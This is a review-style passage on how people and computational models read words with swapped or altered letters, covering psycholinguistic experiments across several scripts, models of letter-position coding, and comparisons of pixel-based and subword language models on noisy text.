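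Much of the appeal of word shapes comes from the word superiority effect. In the 1880s, James McKeen Cattell noticed that people could take in a word as efficiently as a single letter, which made him doubt that people recognise words through their letters at all (Grainger, 2024, *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading*). Around 1970, Reicher and Wheeler separately ran experiments showing that people weren't just seeing part of a word and guessing the rest. In an example from Wheeler's *Processes in Word Recognition* (1970), the word WORD flashes up, and the participant then has to say whether its last letter was D or K. Having seen WOR is no help, because WORK is a word too. People still chose correctly more often after a four-letter word than after a single letter or a nonsense string. Jordan, Akkaya and colleagues (2024) say in *The Reicher-Wheeler paradigm in word recognition research*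 that a range of publications have since misrepresented the procedure and its contribution.

People also identify letters better in a pronounceable nonword than in a string of random consonants, according to *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification* (2025). An invented word has no familiar outline, so the benefit must come from something else, probably familiar combinations of letters. Lally and Rastle (2022), in *Orthographic and feature-level contributions to letter identification*, found that accuracy depended much more on how word-like a string was than on how similar the two answer choices looked. Similar-looking choices reduced accuracy by about the same amount in words, pronounceable nonwords and consonant strings.

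Pelli, Farell and Moore tested in 2003 whether people ever see a word as a single pattern. They measured efficiency by comparing the image strength a person needs to identify a word with the strength an ideal observer needs. An ideal observer combines the faint evidence from every letter, so longer words help it. Efficiency fell in inverse proportion to word length, so people were half as efficient with six-letter words as with three-letter ones. This is what happens when a reader has to detect every letter separately. If people could combine evidence as the ideal observer does, they would be about as efficient with long words as with short ones. The result held for the five most common three-letter words and did not depend on whether the word came from a list of 5, 26 or thousands. The researchers concluded that a word is unreadable unless its letters are separately identifiable.

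Their finding is compatible with the word superiority effect. Knowing which letters tend to occur together can make each one easier to identify, but the reader still needs some information from each letter.

The priming results are also evidence against the idea that people recognize words by their outlines. "Jugde" and "jupte" have nearly the same outline, with tails and tall letters in the same places, yet "jugde" is the better prime for "judge". A word in capitals has hardly any outline beyond its length, yet M4T3R14L still works as a prime. Word shape does help, accounting for about 16% of reading speed in Pelli and Tillman's experiment with flashed words, but it can't explain why people cope so well with swapped letters.

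### Hebrew and Maltese

Hebrew readers cope much worse with some letter swaps. Most Hebrew words consist of a root, usually three consonants, fitted into a pattern of other letters, and the script leaves out most of the vowels. In *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University* (2007), Velan and Frost showed Hebrew-English bilinguals sentences in both languages, one word at a time for 200 milliseconds each, and had them reproduce the sentences with correct spelling. Half the sentences contained three words with neighbouring inner consonants swapped, as in "My sitser accused me of litfing some skitrs".

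*Are all Semitic languages immune to letter transpositions*, by Perea, Gatt and colleagues, reports that participants reproduced 84% of English target words when the letters were jumbled and 86% when they were intact. In Hebrew, the figures were 59% and 84%. The paper also describes a 2011 follow-up by Velan and Frost, in which jumbling Hebrew words without a Semitic root, such as the word for "vase", lowered accuracy by only about 4 points. *The flexibility of letter-position flexibility* (2013) reports eye-tracking evidence that swapped letters severely disrupt the reading of Hebrew words with Semitic structure.

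In *Letter-transposition effects are not universal*, Velan and Frost found that Hebrew readers recognised a word more slowly after a masked prime that swapped the letters of its root. In English or Spanish, such a prime would have sped up recognition. A plausible reason is that many Hebrew roots contain the same consonants in different orders, so the swapped letters can point to a different word.

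Results from Maltese suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Maltese is also a Semitic language with consonantal roots, but it uses the Latin alphabet, writes its vowels, and has taken much of its vocabulary from Romance languages. Perea, Gatt and colleagues repeated the sentence test with twenty students in Malta, swapping two root consonants in each target word. The students reproduced 81.5% of the jumbled Maltese words and 81.0% of the intact ones. The pattern was the same for the 57% of target words in which the swap produced another existing root. Swaps seem to disrupt reading in Hebrew because it combines Semitic roots with a script that omits most vowels, which makes the root letters prominent and puts them close together. The experiments don't separate the effect of the missing vowels from that of the vocabulary's structure.

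### Chinese characters and braille

Chinese readers also tolerate changes of order, though the swapped units are whole characters with their own meanings. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Character Transposition Effect and Locus in Chinese Word Recognition*, gave 56 second-graders a lexical decision task with two-character words. Reversing the word for "watermelon", 西瓜, gives the nonword 瓜西. The children took about 51 milliseconds longer to reject reversed words than pairs of unrelated characters, and made more mistakes with them.

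Adults make such mistakes too, and the position of the swap affects how often. *The sequence effect* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2022) tested university students on words of three and four characters. With four-character words, students wrongly accepted 16% of the nonwords when the first two characters were swapped, 22% when the middle two were, and 28% when the last two were. They were also fastest to reject swaps at the beginning. So Chinese readers, like English readers, are least tolerant of changes at the start of a word. The study did not include replaced characters, so its figures don't measure the size of the transposition effect.

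Braille readers take in letters one after another through the fingertip, so braille can test how much tolerance for swapped letters depends on seeing several letters at once. In an earlier study, Perea and colleagues gave braille readers the "cholocate" and "chotonate" items that produced a large effect in sighted people, and found no reliable difference between the two.

Baciero and colleagues repeated the test with neighbouring letters, using the same base words. Twelve fluent braille readers, all blind or severely visually impaired from birth, decided whether strings were Spanish words. They wrongly accepted 16% of nonwords with two neighbouring letters swapped, such as "laboartorio" for "laboratorio", but 2% of those with the letters replaced. They also took longer to reject the swapped ones (3,231 milliseconds against 3,117), but this difference could be due to chance because there were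 so few readers and their times varied so much.

Baciero and colleagues point out that speech shows the same pattern. In French-language experiments, Dufour and Grainger found that "sadrine" confused listeners who knew "sardine", but "sarafi", which swaps two non-adjacent sounds in "safari", had no such effect. People evidently tolerate small changes of order in touch and hearing as well as in sight, though in sight the letters can move further and still be matched to the word.

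### Vision or learned spelling

Some of people's tolerance for swapped letters comes from general limits on seeing where things are. In the matching experiment by Massol and colleagues, swaps also fooled people when the strings contained digits or symbols. The gap between swapped and replaced neighbours was 33 points for letters, 22 for digits and 16 for symbols. About half of the effect for letters also appears with symbols, which nobody reads as words.

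Swapped letters can also mislead animals that can't read. *Are baboons learning "orthographic" representations* discusses baboons that knew no language but had learned to separate English words from nonwords on a screen. They mistook a nonword for a word more often when it came from swapping a word's middle letters than when it came from replacing them. A computer model of simple learning, which also knew no language, made the same kind of error, though only weakly for two of the simulated animals.

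The extra 11 to 17 points for letters suggest that learning to read adds to the effect of a general visual limit. Massol and Grainger (2022), in *Effects of horizontal displacement and inter-character spacing on transposed-character effects*, tried to separate the two contributions by changing how the strings appeared. Moving the second string sideways made swaps harder to detect for every kind of character, as they expected of a general visual limit. Adding space between the characters also made swaps harder to detect, though it should have made positions clearer and swaps easier to spot. This spacing effect was reliable only with letters and on only one of their measures. They attribute the extra confusion to a way of registering letter order that people acquire when they learn to read, which records which letters come before which and ignores exact positions.

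Researchers still dispute whether readers have this separate mechanism. Massol and colleagues acknowledge that García-Orza, Perea and Muñoz found equally large swap effects for letters, digits and symbols when they used masked primes in the matching task. The larger effect for letters has come from versions of the task without a prime, where people have longer to compare the strings, so it may partly reflect how they compare them.

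The best evidence that vision and vocabulary both matter comes from giving Hebrew readers the matching task. In *Transposed-letter priming effect in Hebrew in the same-different task*, Kinoshita, Norris and Siegelman found that primes with swapped letters helped these readers whatever the structure of the words, although such primes don't help with root-based words in lexical decision. *Transposed Letter Priming Effects and Allographic Variation in Arabic* (2019) reports the same benefit in matching for Arabic, another Semitic language. *Masked transposition priming effects are observed in Korean in the same–different task* (2021) reports it for Korean, where swapped letters had also failed to help in lexical decision.

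In the matching task, people only compare a string with the one they have just seen, so rough information about letter order is enough. To recognise a word, they must tell it apart from every other word they know. Readers of Hebrew, English and Spanish all seem to start with imprecise information about letter order. This rarely matters in English, because few words differ only in the order of their letters. But in Hebrew, the order of the root consonants often distinguishes one word from another, so readers have to work out the order before they can recognise the word.

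## Models of how a damaged word is matched to a known one

To recognise "jugde", a reader has to find the known word it most resembles, so any theory of this must include a way to score how alike two strings are. The transposed-letter effect is a simple test of such a score, which must rate JUGDE as more similar to JUDGE than JUPTE is.

### Letter slots and letter pairs

McClelland and Rumelhart's interactive activation model (1981) is a computer simulation that many later models of word recognition built on. It gives each position in a word its own slot and compares strings slot by slot. JUGDE and JUPTE both match JUDGE in the first, second and fifth slots, so each scores 3 out of 5. In *The Overlap Model* (2008), Gomez, Ratcliff and Perea use a tie like this to argue against slots. McClelland and Rumelhart had suggested that a letter might partly activate neighboring slots, but Gomez and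 colleagues knew of no version of the model that included this.

Larger units don't necessarily help. Seidenberg and McClelland's 1989 model used groups of three neighbouring letters. For JUDGE these are _JU, JUD, UDG, DGE and GE_, where the underscore marks a word edge. JUGDE and JUPTE each share only _JU with it, so they tie again, at 1 out of 5.

Open bigrams break the tie between JUGDE and JUPTE as matches for JUDGE. An open bigram is a pair of letters in a fixed order, with or without other letters between them. JUDGE contains ten: JU, JD, JG, JE, UD, UG, UE, DG, DE and GE. JUGDE has all of these except DG, as Perea, Baciero and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Grading Gray Stimuli Help to Encode Letter Position?*, so it scores 9 out of 10. JUPTE has only JU, JE and UE, so it scores 3. Grainger and van Heuven's 2003 version ignores pairs with more than two letters between them, which removes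 JE and changes the scores to 8 out of 9 and 2 out of 9.

Counting every pair equally also doesn't explain why swapping a word's first two letters slows readers far more than swapping inner ones. UJDGE lacks only the pair JU, so it too scores 9 out of 10. In the SERIOL model, which Whitney set out in *How the brain encodes the order of letters in a printed word*, letter units fire one after another from left to right. The pairs that join the first letter to the second and to the last get the strongest signal, so UJDGE lacks one of the most heavily weighted pairs.

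Gomez and colleagues raise a more basic objection. To work out that J comes before D, a system must already have the positions of both letters. If those positions are accurate, it is unclear why the system would discard them and use a vaguer code.

### Blurred letter positions

In the overlap model, letter positions are imprecise from the start. Each letter of a briefly seen string has a bell curve centred on its true position, so the G in JUGDE is mostly in third place but partly in fourth, where JUDGE has its G. To score the string against a word, the model finds how much of each letter's curve falls in the position where the word has that letter, then adds up the amounts.

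The width of the curves comes from fitting the model to data. In the last of five experiments, the best standard deviation was about 0.6 positions for the first letter and 1.5 on average for the others. With those values, a first letter has 0.60 of its curve in its own slot. Any other letter has 0.26 in its own slot and 0.21 in each neighbouring one. The scores against JUDGE are then:

- JUDGE: 0.60 + 0.26 + 0.26 + 0.26 + 0.26 = 1.64
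- JUGDE: 0.60 + 0.26 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.26 = 1.54
- JUPTE: 0.60 + 0.26 + 0 + 0 + 0.26 = 1.12

JUGDE keeps 94% of the score for the correct spelling, but UJDGE keeps only 73%, because the narrow curve for the first position heavily penalizes a wrong first letter. JUPTE keeps 68%.

Gomez and colleagues tested the model by flashing a string for 60 milliseconds, covering it with a mask of letter fragments, and asking people which of two strings they had seen. In the last experiment, where guessing would give 50%, people were right 58% to 60% of the time when the wrong answer swapped two neighbouring letters but kept the first letter in place. They were right 66% to 74% of the time when it replaced one letter other than the first, and 79% of the time when it swapped the first two. Across all 171 conditions in the five experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with people's accuracy.

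On a subset of these conditions, the correlation with people's error rates was 0.93 for the overlap model, 0.85 for SERIOL and 0.59 for the original open bigrams. The overlap model had an advantage, because Gomez and colleagues had fitted its curves to the same experiments but used the other models with generic settings. They warn against using this comparison to reject the other models.

The spatial coding model also blurs positions, but it scores letters by their positions relative to one another. The model, described in Davis's *The Spatial Coding Model of Visual Word Identification*, numbers each letter by its place in the string and subtracts its place in the known word. When JUGDE is compared with JUDGE, the differences are 0 for J, U and E, +1 for D and −1 for G. The model draws a bell curve around each difference, adds up the curves, and divides the highest point of the total by the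 number of letters in the known word. In Davis's five-letter examples, a letter one place out contributes about 0.6 of a full match, so JUGDE scores (3 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = 0.84. JUPTE, in which only J, U and E match, scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. Separate checks on the first and last letters raise the scores to 0.89 and 0.71.

Relative positions let the model find a word inside a longer string. In "wetbrain", every letter of "brain" is three places further along than expected, so the curves all peak at 3 and the match is perfect. A model that assigned letters to slots counted from the start of the string would miss the word.

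In the table, only the overlap model and the spatial coding model with its end-letter checks give UJDGE a much lower score than JUGDE, a difference needed to explain reading speeds.

| Score against JUDGE | JUGDE | UJDGE | JUPTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slots | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Groups of three letters | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Open bigrams, all pairs equal | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
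| Overlap model, as a share of the perfect score | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Spatial coding, no end-letter checks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Spatial coding, with end-letter checks | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Davis built the scores into a full simulation of word recognition, in which similar words compete with one another, and compared its results with 61 effects from published masked priming experiments. The correlation was 0.95, against 0.63 for the interactive activation model. In one of the experiments, a prime with two inner letters swapped sped up people's responses by 30 milliseconds. The spatial coding model gave a benefit of 31 simulated time steps, and the slot model gave −2. Setting the blur to zero lowered the spatial coding model's correlation to 0.73.

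Models based on open bigrams and models based on blurred letter positions usually predict much the same priming. According to *A backwards glance at words*, their predictions differ for letter pairs in the wrong order, because the string XY activates the open bigram XY and never YX. PRETNIAS is PAINTERS with the inner six letters reversed, and the two strings share no open bigrams if a pair can have at most two letters between them. If readers used only those pairs, PRETNIAS shouldn't help them recognize PAINTERS. Davis reports that reversed-interior primes produced a benefit of only 5 milliseconds with the standard method, but 23 with "sandwich" priming, in which the target also appears briefly before the prime. His model gave 3 and 21 milliseconds. This is evidence against a code made only of nearby ordered pairs, though the effect is small and needs a sensitive method to show up.

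### The noisy channel

Norris and Kinoshita (2012) argue in *Reading through a noisy channel* that no special code for letter order exists. They propose that people represent words as plain sequences of letters, as a dictionary does, and perceive them in the same way as any other visual object. In their account, the reader receives a noisy version of the page and recognizes a word by working out which word most probably produced that input. In *Beyond reading jumbled words*, the summary of a later research project, Kinoshita and Norris describe this as optimal Bayesian inference from uncertain evidence about which letters are present and in what order.

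Bayes' rule states the calculation:

P(word | marks) = P(marks | word) × P(word) ÷ P(marks)

The marks are whatever the reader's eyes have picked up. P(marks | word) is how likely that word is to produce those marks. P(word) is how likely the word was before the reader saw the marks, which depends on how common it is and, in a sentence, on the context. P(marks) is the same for every candidate word, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

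Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader glancing at JUDGE sees D and G in the wrong order one time in ten, and mistakes a letter for one particular unrelated letter one time in fifty. The reader then sees JUGDE with probability 1 in 10, but sees JUPTE only if two such mistakes happen together, with probability 1 in 2,500. JUGDE is therefore much stronger evidence for JUDGE than JUPTE is. The same formula applies to look-alike characters. A reader is more likely to mistake A for 4 than for 6, so M4T3R14L is stronger evidence for MATERIAL than M6T2R76L is.

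Context affects P(word). In "she filled in the from", the letters fit "from" better than "form". Suppose "from" produces these marks nine times in ten and "form" one time in ten. Suppose also that, after "filled in the", the probability of "form" is 1 in 20 and that of "from" is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying gives 0.005 for "form" and 0.00009 for "from", so "form" is more than 50 times as likely despite the letters.

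The formula implies that context should matter more as the letters become less reliable. Pelli and Tillman's reading speeds only weakly support this, because context increased speed by only a slightly larger proportion when the letters were replaced.

Arabic offers more specific evidence for the Bayesian version. An Arabic letter changes shape with its place in the word and its neighbours, so its shape is a clue to letter order. *Transposed Letter Priming Effects and Allographic Variation in Arabic* reports that these shapes affect priming from swapped letters. Blur alone can't explain this effect, because a letter's shape doesn't change how noisy its position is. A Bayesian reader would use the shape to revise its estimate of the order.

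The noisy-channel account's generality is also a weakness. It makes no prediction about a misspelling until someone specifies how likely each perceptual error is, and a researcher who chooses those probabilities to suit the data can fit many different results. The overlap model is compatible with this account, since its bell curves are one possible description of the noise.

### A code made only from letter shapes

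All of these models start from letters that the reader has already identified or nearly identified. In *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020) started from letter shapes instead. They asked how much of jumbled-word reading a model could predict without a vocabulary, letter pairs or an explicit record of position.

The researchers first measured how different characters look from one another. Sixteen people searched for one odd character among fifteen copies of another, such as a W among Ns, for every pairing of 62 letters and digits. Search is slower when two shapes are alike, so the researchers used one divided by the search time as the distance between them. From these distances they derived ten artificial neurons, each with its own strength of response to each character.

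A neuron's response to a pair of letters is a weighted sum of its responses to the two letters:

r(AB) = w₁ r(A) + w₂ r(B)

If the weights are equal, AB and BA get exactly the same response and the neuron can't tell them apart. Subtracting one response from the other shows what a swap changes:

r(AB) − r(BA) = (w₁ − w₂) × (r(A) − r(B))

Suppose a neuron responds to A with strength 10, to U with 3 and to T with 2, and its response to a pair of letters is the sum of these strengths, with the first letter weighted by 0.55 and the second by 0.45. It responds to AT with 6.4 and to TA with 5.6, a change of 0.8. Replacing the A in AT with a U gives 2.55, a change of 3.85. Swaps are hard to notice because the weights are nearly equal. The weights that Agrawal and colleagues estimated differed by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.03 when they shuffled the data.

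They tested the sum on 1,176 searches in which both the odd item and its surroundings were pairs of letters. The model's predictions correlated with people's performance at 0.85, close to the 0.90 ceiling set by the consistency of the data. If people had special detectors for common pairs such as TH, the model's errors should have been larger for those pairs than for rare ones such as HH, but they were not. The model also fitted searches among six-letter strings, equally well for words (TEAPOT) and invented strings (TEAGET).

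Another eight people searched among letter pairs that were upright or upside down. They found AB among BAs faster when the letters were upright, but orientation made no difference to finding AA among BBs. So familiarity with upright letters makes the weights more unequal and letter order easier to see. Agrawal and colleagues say they can't tell whether this comes from seeing the letters often or from knowing the language. Their participants were all fluent readers of English, so a model without any vocabulary may still reflect some effects of literacy.

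A lexical decision experiment linked the model to reading. Sixteen people judged whether strings were real words, using 450 words and 450 nonwords. They took longer to reject PENICL, which resembles PENCIL, than heavily jumbled strings such as VTAOCE. If the resemblance to a stored word causes the delay, the model's distance between the nonword and the word should predict it. The correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.36 for edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other. The model also reproduced two other findings, that people were slower to reject nonwords with swapped letters than with replaced letters, and slower when the swap was in the middle of the word than at its edge.

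For that result, however, the researchers kept the neurons' responses to single letters but refitted the position weights to the lexical decision times. When they used weights from the search experiment with six-letter strings, the correlation fell to 0.39, which explains about 15% of the variance instead of half. Without refitting, visual resemblance therefore predicts only a modest part of the difficulty. It also explains little of the response time for correctly spelled words, which was best predicted by how common the word is.

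Agrawal and colleagues then scanned the brains of 17 people doing the same task with 64 strings. Of the regions they examined, only the lateral occipital area, which responds to the shapes of objects, had activity patterns that matched the visual distances between strings. Average activity in the visual word form area, which responds to written words, rose with decision time (correlations of 0.52 for words and 0.47 for nonwords). They conclude that the lateral occipital area holds the letter code and the visual word form area compares it with stored words.

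The evidence for this division of labour is suggestive at best. The lateral occipital area's correlation with visual distance was only 0.16, and its correlation with similarity of meaning was about as strong. Longer decisions may also raise activity in a region that takes no part in the comparison.

In the equation, the change caused by a swap depends on r(A) − r(B), so swapping two letters that look alike should be harder to notice than swapping two that look different. Marcet and colleagues found no such difference in their earlier experiments, though they could have missed a small one.

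### What image networks learn from training on words

A shape-based model can't show how readers come to register letter order, because its weights come from adults who already read. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) trained networks and examined how the training changed them. They used CORnet-Z, an image-recognition network whose layers roughly correspond to stages of the visual system, and first trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They then trained some copies to recognize 1,000 written words as well, in varying fonts, sizes, positions and cases. The other, "illiterate" copies received the same amount of further training on photographs alone.

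The illiterate and word-trained networks both receive pixels, so any difference between them must come from what they learned. In the layer just before the output, the illiterate networks had an average of 4 units that responded mainly to writing. The word-trained networks had 40 to 100, most of which preferred the script they had learned. The word-trained networks also represented letter pairs as more different from one another, starting in the middle layers. They recognised about 88% of French test words, and their accuracy on photographs barely fell.

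The researchers then tested which letters and positions made each unit respond. They showed strings with one preferred letter among others, such as "xoxx", and varied the letter's place in the string and the string's place in the image. In the first layer, every word-selective unit responded to its letter only at one place in the image. In the layer before the output, 83% responded to a letter at a given place in the word, wherever the word appeared. Most units there encode a letter and its place, such as "G in first place", counting from the nearer end of the word.

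The networks used the spaces around words to convert a letter's position in the image into its position in the word. Some units in the early layers respond to a letter only when it has a blank beside it, which normally marks the start or end of a word. Agrawal and Dehaene call these units "space bigrams", meaning open bigrams in which one character is a space. When they put spaces between all the letters, units in the second and third layers responded to their preferred letter beside any blank, but units in the next layer still preferred the first letter of the whole string. These later units combine signals from many earlier ones, and the units that detect word edges also inhibit those for middle letters.

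The resulting code represents position precisely for letters near the ends of a word and less precisely for those in the middle, much like the position curves that Gomez and colleagues assumed. Agrawal and Dehaene argue that this explains why readers tolerate swapped middle letters. Nobody trained the networks on misspellings, so the imprecision came from learning to recognise correct words. But the networks learned only 1,000 words, while an adult reader knows tens of thousands. With so few words to tell apart, a network may never need exact positions in the middle of a word. The resemblance to human readers would be strong evidence only if the networks learned a realistic vocabulary.

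Pixel input made a position code possible in the experiment, but the code came from training on words, not from training on photographs. This is fairly direct evidence that a pixel language model must learn to handle swapped letters, as expected.

Agrawal and Dehaene's networks process all the letters of a word at once and cannot switch to reading letter by letter, as people seem to do when words are strongly rotated or their letters are far apart. Under those conditions, people slow down in proportion to the length of the word. According to Agrawal and Dehaene, brain imaging shows that regions involved in directing attention also become active.

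### How much English loses without letter order

Tolerating swaps is useful only if it rarely leads to the wrong word. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured this risk by putting the inner letters of every word in alphabetical order. JUDGE and JUGDE both become JDGUE, while JUPTE, which has two letters of JUDGE replaced, becomes JPTUE. The method therefore removes swaps of inner letters but keeps replacements. It also makes "form" and "from" identical.

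The British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, contains 1,094,782 distinct strings. Sorting the letters between the first and last of each string made 1,372 of them, about 0.13%, identical to another. Sorting all the letters did this to 13,904, or 1.27%. Keeping the end letters in place therefore cuts the number of ambiguous strings by a factor of about ten.

The percentages understate how often the problem comes up in reading, because they count rare strings and common words equally. The 1,372 ambiguous strings occur 1,828 times each on average, for a total of 2.5 million occurrences, or about one word in forty in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. With all the letters sorted, the share rises to more than a third of the text. Some of the pairs are very common words, such as "there" and "three" or "could" and "cloud".

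Context usually shows which word the writer meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word and had BERT use the rest of the sentence to choose among the candidates. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time for words with sorted inner letters and 97.0% for fully sorted ones. It did badly on some rarer pairs, such as "spectre" and "sceptre", where it identified "spectre" only 39% of the time. The rest of the sentence was spelled correctly, which made the test easier. Sperduti and Moreo also did not compare BERT with the rule of always choosing the more common word, which would do well on pairs that differ as much in frequency as "could" and "cloud".

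They then trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, with a new tokenizer for each version of the text. One model got normal text, one got text with the inner letters of each word sorted, and one got text with all the letters of each word sorted. The table shows average scores on eight language-understanding tests from the GLUE benchmark.

| Training text | After 500,000 steps | After 2 million steps |
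|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.712 | Not trained this long |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

The model with sorted inner letters nearly matched the normal model, but it needed four times as much training, and the normal model might also have improved with more training. Both sorted models were much worse at judging whether sentences were grammatical. At 500,000 steps, the normal model scored 0.195 on that test, compared with 0.106 for the model with inner letters sorted and 0.072 for the one with all letters sorted.

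This experiment measures how much information letter order carries in English. Sperduti and Moreo acknowledge that it doesn't show that BERT can read scrambled words as people do. Sorting always turns "judge" into "jdgue", so the model learns a consistent new spelling.

### What still divides the theories

Models that assign each letter to a fixed slot, with no blur in position, can't explain why readers treat JUGDE as more like JUDGE than JUPTE is. The remaining models differ mainly on whether this tolerance for swapped letters comes from noisy vision, from a code that readers develop specially for letters, or from both.

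If people accept JUGDE because they are unsure where each letter is, making the positions clearer should help them reject it. Perea and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Marcet and others that tested this. Highlighting the altered letters reduced the transposed-letter effect to 109 milliseconds. When the letters appeared one at a time, for 200 milliseconds each, the effect was still 75 milliseconds. In their own experiment, Perea and colleagues shaded the letters of each string from light to dark to indicate their order. Among 36 students, the shading had no detectable influence on the effect, and it slowed responses to real words by 18 milliseconds.

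These results are hard to explain by visual noise alone, especially since the strings stayed on the screen until people responded. The overlap model assumes that unlimited viewing can make letter positions accurate. An optimal Bayesian reader should also use every available clue, including the shading. But readers have no practice in using shades of grey to order letters, so they may have been unable to use the shading.

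Massol and Grainger combine visual noise with a special code for letters to explain why swapped letters can be harder to spot than swapped symbols. On their theory, a reader first registers each character's place relative to the point of gaze, with noise that grows towards the edge of vision. The reader then forms a record of letter order that doesn't depend on where the eyes are pointing. This account fits the broadest set of results, but it is harder to refute because it can explain them with two sources of error.

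Knowledge of common letter combinations also seems to matter. "Mohter" is extremely easy to mistake for "mother", and Fernández-López and Perea (2023), in *A Letter is a Letter and its Co-Occurrences*, attribute this to TH being much more frequent than HT in the middle of words. Agrawal and colleagues found no sign of such knowledge in visual search. The two findings are compatible if readers use this knowledge after the visual stage, a possibility that Agrawal and colleagues leave open. A Bayesian model can include the knowledge by giving TH a higher prior probability than HT.

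Models that blur letter positions have trouble with repeated letters. In the overlap model, one letter in the string can count towards two copies of that letter in a word, because the curve for its position spreads across both places. Gomez and colleagues found that people tended to avoid choosing strings with a doubled letter, even when they had seen one. According to *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition* (2026), the model could fit this result only with a different setting for answers that contained a repeated letter. Davis's model avoids double counting by letting each letter of the string match only one letter of the word.

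The theories disagree most about clutter, which few of them were built to handle. In J.U.D.G.E, every letter is intact and in order. If the dots take up positions, the string matches JUDGE in only 1 slot out of 5, because only the J is in its usual place. With the limit of two intervening characters, 4 out of 9 open bigrams match, and without the limit all 10 do. People presumably set the dots aside before comparing the string with any word, but a theory that starts from a clean row of letters doesn't explain how.

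## Controlled comparisons of pixel and subword language models

A pixel language model has to match an image of a damaged word to a word it knows, much as a person does. Researchers test whether using images helps by training a pixel model and a subword model on similar text, damaging the test sentences in the same way for both, and comparing how much each model's performance drops.

### Translating from a picture of the sentence

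Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) made an early comparison of this kind, using translation systems, in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*. They cited the experiments on jumbled words and leet, and suggested that people can read such text partly because they process it visually.

Salesky and colleagues' translation system draws the raw sentence as a greyscale image, without using a tokenizer. It cuts the image into overlapping slices, each as tall as the line, and a small image-processing layer turns each slice into a vector. The rest is an ordinary translation model, which writes its English output in subword tokens. They trained such a model for each of seven languages on about 200,000 sentences from TED talks, and tuned a subword model on the same sentences for comparison.

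They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The two models were close on clean text. The subword model led by 0.4 to 1.3 points in six languages, and the pixel model led by 1.5 in German. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters in every German word, the subword model's score fell from 33.6 to 1.9, which means its translations were useless, while the pixel model's fell from 35.1 to 25.9.

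The overlapping slices alone could have produced this advantage. To check, the researchers trained a third model on overlapping groups of three characters, with no images. It did as well as the others on clean German, scoring 34.6 points. With swaps in half of the words, it scored 10.8, against 13.1 for the subword model and 29.4 for the pixel model, so the gain came from the picture. The three-character model has separate, unrelated rows in its table for "gau" and "gua", whereas pictures of the two share most of their ink.

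Subword models can get some of the gain without pixels. Running the French test sentences through the Google Docs spellchecker raised the subword model's score on swapped letters from 2.4 to 23.8, slightly above the pixel model's 22.0 without a spellchecker. But in German the spellchecker didn't improve the subword model's score, and its wrong corrections lowered the pixel model's score from 25.9 to 14.1. With BPE-dropout, a training method that varies how the tokenizer splits each word, the subword model scored 36.7 on clean German, higher than the pixel model. The pixel model scored higher only when more than about a tenth of the words contained errors.

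The pixel model's advantage was much smaller on real errors, falling from 24 points with a swap in every word to about 2 on German Reddit comments. On Reddit comments, it scored 26.3 against 26.4 for the subword model in French, 20.4 against 18.2 in German and 5.2 against 4.3 in Japanese. On Russian patent abstracts, many of which contain stray Latin letters from scanning, it scored 10.5 against 9.9. These texts also differ greatly from TED talks in subject and style, which lowered every model's score and may have hidden part of the difference.

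### PIXEL and its masked patches

*Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from translation to a general-purpose model called PIXEL. As with BERT, developers pretrain PIXEL once on unlabelled text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a particular task.

PIXEL's renderer draws the text on a strip 16 pixels high and cuts it into up to 529 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear layer converts the pixel values of each square into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that marks the square's position in the strip.

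During pretraining, the program hides a quarter of the squares in runs of up to six, so that whole words often disappear and the model can't fill the gap just by finishing a half-visible letter. An encoder with 86 million parameters processes the remaining squares, and a smaller network, the decoder, predicts the hidden ones. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the predicted pixels and the true ones. BERT's pretraining is similar, except that BERT predicts missing tokens. After pretraining, the researchers replace the decoder with a classifier, so PIXEL can label text but can't generate it.

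The comparison with BERT is fairly well controlled because both models learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.1 billion words for PIXEL and 3.3 billion for BERT. On clean English, PIXEL nearly matched BERT at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on (96.7% against 97.2%). It was weaker on the GLUE tests of language understanding, where it averaged 74.1 against 80.0. The largest gap was in judging whether sentences are grammatical (38.4 against 60.3).

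Rust and colleagues tested robustness with Zeroé, a benchmark with about ten kinds of low-level noise, including shuffled letters, missing vowels, inserted symbols, keyboard typos and phonetic spellings. They replaced its visual attack with one that uses look-alike characters from the Unicode Consortium's list of easily confused characters. Most kinds of noise hardly affected either model's accuracy at labelling parts of speech. But with look-alike characters, PIXEL's accuracy stayed above 92% while BERT's fell to 38%. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, noise reduced both models' accuracy, and PIXEL's generally fell less.

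BERT's collapse is probably better evidence about its vocabulary than about reading. BERT's tokenizer barely covers the Coptic alphabet, so it replaced 94% of Coptic words with a placeholder for unknown text, and BERT labelled 26.5% of words correctly. Replacing English letters with look-alikes from other alphabets presumably has much the same effect. PIXEL was nearly certain to succeed because the look-alikes give it almost the same picture as the original text.

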